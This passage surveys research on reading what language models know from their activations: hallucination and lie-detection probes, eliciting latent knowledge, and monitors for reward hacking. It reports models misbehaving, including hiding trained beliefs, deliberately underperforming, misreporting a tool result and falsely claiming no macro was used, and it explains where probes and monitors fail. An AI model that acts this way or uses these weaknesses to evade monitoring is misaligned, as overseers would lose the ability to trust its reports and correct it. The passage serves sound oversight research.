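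The threshold must also work on the new files. Suppose that on the old files, scores average 0 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector flags scores above 1, it flags 16% of right answers. If every score is 2 points higher on the new files, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the same threshold flags 84% of right answers.

### Failures outside the training data

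Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, using a larger model to compare each SQuAD answer with the reference. In RAGTruth, models answered questions, summarised news, or described a business from structured data. These are the AUROCs with Llama 2 7B:

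| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Flag every business description | 0.71 | – |

ReDeEP combines a measure of how much attention draws on the supplied documents with a measure of how much the MLPs change the prediction. The rule in the last row ignores the response. It does about as well as several detectors because the model hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The prompts for these descriptions contain JSON data, which a probe recognised perfectly from the activations. A detector can therefore do well on RAGTruth by recognising JSON, but this does not help on SQuAD.

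A probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task can't use this shortcut, and it also had an AUROC of 0.51 on SQuAD. But at the same layer it reached only 0.57 on new answers from its own task, so it was little better than chance even before it was moved to a new dataset. The experiment shows that an operator shouldn't use these detectors on new data. It is weaker evidence that no internal signal could transfer to new data.

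*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports similar failures. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, and 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one. HaluEval's wording may cause some of that mismatch. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the wording alone is nearly enough to identify the answer.

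Training the probe on three datasets improved its transfer to a fourth for all five instruction-tuned models tested. The reported gains for three of these models were 23 to 42 percentage points. For the older GPT-2 models, the gain was at most about 5 points. A hospital would therefore do better to collect labels from many departments than more labels from one.

### A direction learned from trivia

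Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had more success with a probe applied before the model writes anything. They gave TriviaQA questions to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. The probe is a direction, calculated as the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it answered incorrectly. They chose the layer using TriviaQA alone, then applied the same direction to other question sets.

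They compared it with two baselines. One is a classifier that predicts from the text of the question whether this particular model will succeed, also trained on TriviaQA. The other is the model's stated confidence. These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models:

| Test questions | Question text | Stated confidence | Trivia direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
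| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text of the question was slightly more informative than the activations. On birth years and cities, the trivia direction beat both baselines, question text and stated confidence, for every model. Its lead was less consistent on other tasks. Question text did better on medals for one Qwen model, and stated confidence did better on sums for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.91 compared with 0.84), although the paper's text describes the direction as ahead in both cases. Neither baseline uses token probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show what the direction adds to the usual confidence scores.

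The direction was nearly useless on GSM8K even though it worked on simple sums, so numbers are not the problem. Solving a word problem takes several steps, and an error can arise in any of them after the probe is applied. The models also solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out much reasoning. Directions trained on GSM8K itself worked reasonably well, so the activations did contain a usable signal. Training on 2,560 trivia questions was enough for the direction to match its full performance on the other sets, but on GSM8K it stayed near chance even with more than 48,000.

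Transfer within mathematics seems easier. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes on a reasoning model transferred well between GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Their probabilities were less accurate on AIME, a much harder competition. Probes trained on logic puzzles didn't reliably work on mathematics.

Results also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. Probes on a Llama model beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on data from their training dataset and by 15.2 points on the other two datasets. Probes on a Gemma model and a Qwen model did worse than that baseline, on average, on the other two datasets. Gemma's probes did better than Qwen's on data from their training dataset but no better on the others.

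### What carries over

In the trivia experiment, some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt demanded an answer. Those questions lay at the far negative end of the direction, beyond the ones the models got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may measure confidence.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated whether an answer was correct from whether the model judged it correct. Four models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged each answer in a separate prompt. Correctness and judgement usually agree, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting either. Lu therefore examined cases where the model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one.

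A probe that tracks correctness should rate right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed. Probes trained on correctness labels in one subject and tested in the other rated the wrong answer higher in all eight comparisons, in 57% to 87% of pairs. Lu also split the activations into one part associated with correctness and another associated with the model's judgement. Only the judgement part kept its meaning in the other subject.

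These disagreements are a selected group, and Lu doesn't estimate how common they are. The same probe could rank errors well on ordinary answers, where the model's judgement mostly matches correctness. But an operator could get much of that ranking by asking the model whether its answer is true, and the probe would miss the errors that the model confidently endorses.

Wording can't explain every case in which a probe transfers to a new topic. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers classified Spanish-English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a classifier that used only the words reached 49%. These statements came from researchers rather than from the model's own mistakes, so the result doesn't settle which signal a probe would use to detect those mistakes.

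### Difficulty for people and for models

Easy-to-hard generalization usually starts from questions that are easy for people, which may not be easy for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model difficulty on the same competition mathematics problems. It measured human difficulty from the results of students who had taken the competitions, and model difficulty from how often a model solved each problem in repeated attempts.

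Linear probes read both from the activations before the model began its answer. The rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.83 to 0.87, but the correlation with the model's own success rate was only 0.40 to 0.64. The gap widened as one model, GPT-OSS-20B, spent more effort on reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC for predicting success | Correlation with own success rate | Correlation with human difficulty |
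|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The first two columns of results come from three other mathematics datasets. A small neural network raised the AUROC at high effort back to 0.76, so some of the signal remained but was no longer linear. The correlation may also have fallen partly because of how it was measured. GPT-OSS attempted each problem five times, and if it succeeded every time on most problems, there was little variation left to predict.

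The probe for the model's own success predicted failures better than the students' results did at every level of effort. Human difficulty could replace labels when training a detector, because people can often tell that a question is hard without knowing the answer, but the detector would flag many problems that this model solves easily. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether probes trained in one field, such as mathematics, work in another, such as programming.

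### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early test of the whole strategy in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". For addition, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he would call 327 + 471 = 898 true and 327 + 471 = 798 false. They trained a separate version of each of eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, for each of 12 kinds of question, which gave 96 quirky models.

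Each kind of question also had a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. The probes learned from the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, where a person could check the answers. The main test used the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts, where the model's answers followed the faulty rule. Mallen and colleagues summarised the result as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

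$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor, 0.53, is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The ceiling, 0.87, is the AUROC of a probe trained on the true answers to hard questions in Alice's contexts. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. It was a logistic regression that used activations from two versions of the prompt, one with each possible answer added.

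Probes on late layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead of the truth, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that gave nearly the best results on easy questions. Choosing the layer this way requires no labels for hard questions. Adding unlabeled hard questions to the training data did not help. One unsupervised method recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when trained on all the data.

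They also built an anomaly detector that used the outputs of probes at every layer to compute each question's Mahalanobis distance from Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

However, a detector could do this by detecting that the prompt no longer contained the name "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data. This usually made detection worse. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors still did well on arithmetic, but their average for Llama on other subjects was close to chance. In some of those subjects, Llama had not properly learned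 the faulty rule, so there was little to detect.

Their detectors also worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when their answers differed, so they were recognising Bob's way of answering, whether or not it led to a mistake. Such detectors could help someone who wants to know when a model has switched methods, but they would flag many correct answers.

Quirky models may also make transfer look easier than it is, because they were trained to give the right answers in Alice's contexts. In the later study, this training included hard questions. Nobody could provide such training for questions that people can't grade.

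### When two explanations fit every training label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can pass every check on its training questions and fail completely elsewhere. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. The probe is trained on conversations with allies to predict the true bit. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that always deceived rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

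In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the labels can't determine which one the probe learns. This probe followed the expected answer. A probe trained on labelled conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000, so the truth was still readable. On a Llama model, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Because the prompt contains the secret bit, these probes may only be detecting a stored copy of it, which is much easier than judging a diagnosis.

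The same ambiguity could affect any detector trained on gradable questions, where the right answer is nearly always the one a grader would approve. The two may differ on questions that graders get wrong, and the training labels don't show whether the detector will then identify the right answer or the approved one.

This problem also occurs in a larger model. On Llama 3.3 70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well among five types of true and false statements. But they failed to detect answers that flatter the user or lies in a setting that reverses the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on every type worked for all of them, so a shared direction existed, but finding it required examples of each.

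### Checking a detector when nobody has the answers

Researchers can't measure an AUROC without graded answers, so they have to use substitutes for questions that people can't grade. The hardest sums in the quirky datasets, for example, are hard only because the numbers are large, and a calculator can check them.

The most common approach is to withhold labels that exist. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on simple statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on tasks whose labels they had withheld. The probe separated malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

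They then made the tests more realistic. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods also scored political opinions, which have no correct answer, about as confidently as solutions to math problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that without labels, such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

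Testing against withheld labels can expose a bad detector, but a detector that passes may still fail on harder questions. Measuring how fast performance falls as the gap in difficulty grows partly addresses this problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) did this for whole models rather than probes, and found that training helped less the further the test questions were in difficulty from the training questions. An operator could extend such a trend to questions no one can grade, but would have to assume that it continues beyond the hardest questions people can check.

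Another substitute is a deliberately weak grader. Researchers choose a task that people do badly, let them label it, and keep the true answers for the final test. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a task on which human labels were only 60% accurate. This is a good way to test whether a method can do better than its teachers. It doesn't allow an operator to check a detector against weak labels alone. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the grader's mistakes are random, a grader with accuracy $a$ changes the measured AUROC to

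$$0.5 + (2a - 1)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5).$$

If a grader is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are random, an excellent detector with an AUROC of 0.90 will appear to have an AUROC of 0.58. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a detector that copies the grader's errors would score higher than one that correctly identifies the model's errors.

The correct answers to some questions become known later. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and an autopsy may reveal what a patient had. An operator can store the detector's scores now and compare them with the outcomes later, without anyone having to grade the answers. A modest number of outcomes would reveal a reversed detector, meaning one with an AUROC below 0.5. By a standard approximation, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.97 with 10 wrong and 10 right answers, and 0.65 to 0.85 with 50 of each.

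Settled questions are rarely typical. Doctors order a biopsy when they already suspect something, so confirmed cases differ from those that stay open. The hospital may also have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Testing a random sample of the open cases would remove the selection bias wherever a test exists. For questions that no test will ever settle, the hospital would still have to rely on their resemblance to the settled ones.

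## Reading what a model knows when people cannot check its answer

Suppose a model names the wrong disease for a patient whom no specialist can diagnose from the file. The doctor reads the same confident text in each of three cases. The model may have no information that points to the right disease. It may represent the right disease internally but write a different one. Or it may have taken a shortcut, such as copying the diagnosis from an old letter in the file, and then claimed to have reviewed the tests carefully.

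Here, a model "knows" something only in the sense that its activations contain the information and the information can affect what it does. A model that copied the letter may represent that it did so, which conflicts with its text, and an overseer can look for that conflict. A model that does not know its answer is wrong has no such conflict, and its activations may be exactly the same as if the answer were right, as in the two worlds of the first section.

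*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes both kinds of conflict in Anthropic's models. On one mathematics problem, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, in its reasoning but kept answering 48. On a programming task that prohibited macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its script setting "No_macro_used" to true.

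Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals the shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions in a cybersecurity test and then carrying them out. Anyone who reads that reasoning can catch the violation without a probe. Internal signals are more valuable when the written reasoning is false or doesn't mention the shortcut.

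### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. In the set-up that Multicore summarises on the forum LessWrong, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner chooses actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering, because it has to predict the false footage, but a person watching the footage sees nothing wrong.

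One approach is to train a second model, called a reporter, to answer questions about the first model's internal state, using answers people supply for situations they understand. Two different kinds of reporter could give the same answers in training. A direct translator reports what the first model represents as true, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe from the available evidence. Their answers differ only where the person would be mistaken, which is where people need the reporter.

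Mistakes in the training labels make this worse. Suppose a hospital trains a reporter on 1,000 old files, and specialists mislabelled 30 of them. If the model represents the right diagnosis for all 1,000, a direct translator's answers differ from 30 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator's answers match them all. Training to match the labels therefore favours the simulator. Collecting more labels from the same specialists doesn't help, because the simulator predicts their mistakes too.

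The hospital could favour simple reporters, hoping that reading out a fact is easier than imitating a specialist. Christiano and colleagues object that this may fail if the model's internal concepts are very different from people's, because translating them could be harder than imitating a person. This worst-case argument doesn't show that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. The quirky models in the previous section gave more encouraging results, although those models had been rewarded for correct answers in some contexts.

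### A search for truth without labels

If human labels cause the ambiguity, an obvious response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, do this by using a logical property of truth. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that respects this rule:

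1. Write each question $q$ twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$).
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from the first group and the average "no" activation from the second, so that a probe can't simply detect which word is at the end.
4. Train a probe that gives each version a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

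$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term lowers the loss when one of the probabilities is small. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and with 0.9 and 0.9 it is 1.45.

A probe that gives 1 to every true version and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that does the reverse. An operator therefore needs outside information, such as a few questions with known answers, to tell whether 1 means "true" or "false".

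Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found a deeper problem. They prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency rule. To see why, take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the patient is a child. Let $c(q)$ be 1 if the patient is a child and 0 otherwise, and set

$$p(x^+) = c(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - c(q).$$

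The two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. This probe outputs "yes" for every question about a child and "no" for every question about an adult.

The proof shows that such solutions exist but doesn't show that training will find them. A simple probe can find one only if the activations represent the necessary pattern, and Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features besides truth would fit that pattern. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* reports experiments in which unsupervised methods found other prominent features instead of knowledge. Similarly, Canavan and colleagues later found that methods meant to judge political statements sorted them by political leaning.

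*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly fixes this problem by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This can remove a distracting feature that differs between clusters, such as the patient's age group, but not one that varies within clusters in the same way as truth.

Human belief is a feature of this kind. A specialist who thinks "yes" is right also thinks "no" is wrong, so a probe that tracks the specialist's opinion also has zero loss. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but it therefore does not rule out the human simulator. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* predicts that future unsupervised methods will also have difficulty telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

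### Lies under instruction and lies from training

Under a common definition, lying requires only that the speaker believes the statement is false, so a model that represents one answer and states another is lying. Researchers can test a detector for this by building models that lie on purpose. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran such a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*.

The first part used lies that models told under instruction. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked normally, then asked them again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or 64 that encouraged lying. They did this with 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and compared four detectors:

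- **Apollo probe:** a probe trained on true and false facts that follow honest or deceptive instructions. It averages its score over the tokens of the response.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a probe that reads the activations when the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it just lied.
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
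- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the response and the written reasoning but not the instruction to lie.

All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This suggests that stronger models might represent their own dishonesty more clearly. But a model told to lie has that instruction in its prompt, and a probe could be detecting the instruction rather than the dishonesty.

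For the second part, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to hide something without being instructed to. One type believed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Another type deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English and denied doing so.

Training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee that it believes otherwise, because it might come to believe the falsehood or merely learn a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For their own models, they kept only responses whose reasoning clearly mentioned the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected new tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the ending can depend on the speaker's gender.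 On such tasks, the Qwen 3.5 models used the intended gender in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%.

The table gives the median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it accepts, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
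|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues selected responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This selection would have excluded a model that kept its hidden belief out of its reasoning, and the judge would probably have missed its lies.

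The Apollo probe's result of 0.52 is partly due to its strict threshold, which flags only 1% of ordinary responses. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 9% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best threshold would raise that to 0.68. So the probe still ranked lies above honest responses moderately well, but an operator who set the threshold on ordinary conversations would probably have missed nearly all the lies.

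Training isn't the only cause of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen models written instructions to keep the gender secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly. These two detectors seem to fail on this style of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version, so its decline seems to come from the training.

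Headline results can also depend on small technical choices. An earlier study of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73%.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. An auditor might treat a detector's output as one clue among several, which requires only a moderate signal. A safety argument might need a claim such as "this model does not have that goal, with 95% probability". They consider the first use plausible and the second well out of reach. Their test may be too easy, since none of the models had been trained to evade the detectors. It can also include only lies that researchers can somehow verify, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.

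### Probes for knowing shortcuts

Reward hacking means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. For example, a coding agent might find the hidden tests and write a program that passes them without solving the problem. Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for an internal sign of reward hacking in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026).

Goodfire computed a direction from the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples, much like $\delta$ in the section on probes. To find out what the direction represents, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-conversion model that hid information in a nearly invisible signal so that it could cheat later. Neither passage resembles the code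 examples, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a style of code.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model reading the agent's reasoning misses. A probe needs far less computation than a second language model, so an operator could run it during a task and stop the agent before it finishes. This would be especially useful if agents hide their actions. Goodfire says models tried to tamper with their own transcripts in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

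Some of these extra catches could be due to chance, as with Carmichael's probes. The result also depends on who decides what counts as a hack. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three agent benchmarks. It counted copying memorised solutions despite instructions not to, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. An agent can do either of the last two and still solve the task honestly.

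Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that people and language models can both be unreliable at identifying reward hacking. If a probe is tested against a judge's labels and catches a hack the judge missed, the catch counts as a false alarm. Efroni avoids this by planting hacks in a set of programming tasks so that a program can check whether an agent used one. These tasks would give cleaner labels for testing probes, although a planted hack may be easier to recognise than one nobody thought of.

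### How many flags are right when cheating is rare

Some models cheat much less often than those Goodfire tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tests, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

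Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cheating runs and flags 1% of honest ones. These are the results for 10,000 runs at four of Gray Swan's cheating rates:

| Model | Cheating runs | Caught | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80 | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 110 | 88 | 99 | 47% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 800 | 640 | 92 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1,860 | 1,488 | 81 | 95% |

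For GPT-6.2 Astra, a reviewer could read the 163 flagged runs instead of all 10,000 and find 64 of the 80 that involved cheating. But if the operator automatically stopped every flagged run, most of the stopped runs would not involve cheating.

The 0.8% rate is uncertain. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If each scenario has one variant, there were 125 runs, and 0.8% is one run. The 95% interval for the true rate would then be about 0.02% to 4.4%, and the share of flags that are correct would range from about 2% to 79%. Cheating rates measured by automated monitors also tend to be too low. The AI Security Institute describes its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

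A false alarm rate of even 1% can be too high for a large developer. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. Flagging 1% of them would leave reviewers with 4.8 million transcripts to read.

### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe answers only the question that its developers thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that could reveal something nobody was looking for. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One, the verbalizer $V$, receives a single activation vector $h$ and writes a short description $z$ of it. The other, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the squared error

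$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

No one has to label what an activation means. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description allows a better reconstruction, which should favour descriptions that contain the main information in the vector. Quality is measured by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

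where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is missing from the descriptions, and a sign of an error could be in the missing part.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on ordinary summaries of text. They then checked for such a code by rewording the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the information is mostly in the plain meaning of the words.

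In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. This misreported the tool's result, but a check against an answer key would have missed the error because 491 is correct. The method's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. An attribution graph supported this account. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote the number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

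The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. They asked the model for a random odd number, but included a formula in the prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description had captured how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

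The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure reliability only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs this way, and the verbalizer is a capable language model that might infer a plausible belief the activation doesn't contain.

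For beliefs, the researchers used an indirect test. They counted how often descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated, then changed the situation in ways that should raise or lower that suspicion. The counts moved in the expected direction. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the suspicion in its text. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both conversations about designing evaluations. On one evaluation, however, it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because the researchers had examined only 50 tokens of each response.

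These tests support using the descriptions to compare situations, but they don't give a calibrated probability that a particular answer is wrong. The most practical result comes from audits of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its own reward system and to hide this. AI agents found the cause of its behavior more often when they had the descriptions, even without access to its training data. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a later layer didn't mention the cause.

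The method's computational demands limit its use. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a response takes hundreds of times more text than the response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An overseer could use a probe to find suspicious passages and run the verbalizer only on those.

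### Forecasts, where the answer does not exist yet

When a model forecasts an event, nobody knows the answer yet. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* studied this case with an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Eternis. Researchers from Eternis and Goodfire trained probes on questions that had since been resolved, so they had labels. The assumption is that a signal learned from past events also works on future ones.

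The probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated confidence (AUROC 0.756 compared with 0.758), but its probabilities were better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. However, the probe had learned from questions whose outcomes were known, and an operator could use the same questions to correct the stated confidence, for instance by replacing 93% with 70%. In the study's mathematics test, after a correction of this kind, a trained model's stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143).

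The probe improved the ranking more clearly on other models. On GLM-4.5-Air, its AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. When the researchers excluded cases in which the reasoning already contained a probability, the probe's lead was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. On the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding lead was 0.055, with an interval that included zero.

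The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning shows what a forecast depends on. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those the reasoning didn't change beyond normal variation. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of those 107 cases. The researchers call the probe a lie detector for this reason, but they compared its score with the model's own forecast, not with actual outcomes. An article can influence a forecast without affecting the written reasoning and still make the forecast more accurate.

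For many wrong forecasts, the model may not contain a better answer. The forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and only about 30% of the time when they didn't. The researchers also made a 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning first. When that answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the other answers to which the model gave some probability. A probe might still warn that such a forecast is doubtful, but improving the forecast would require more evidence about the event.
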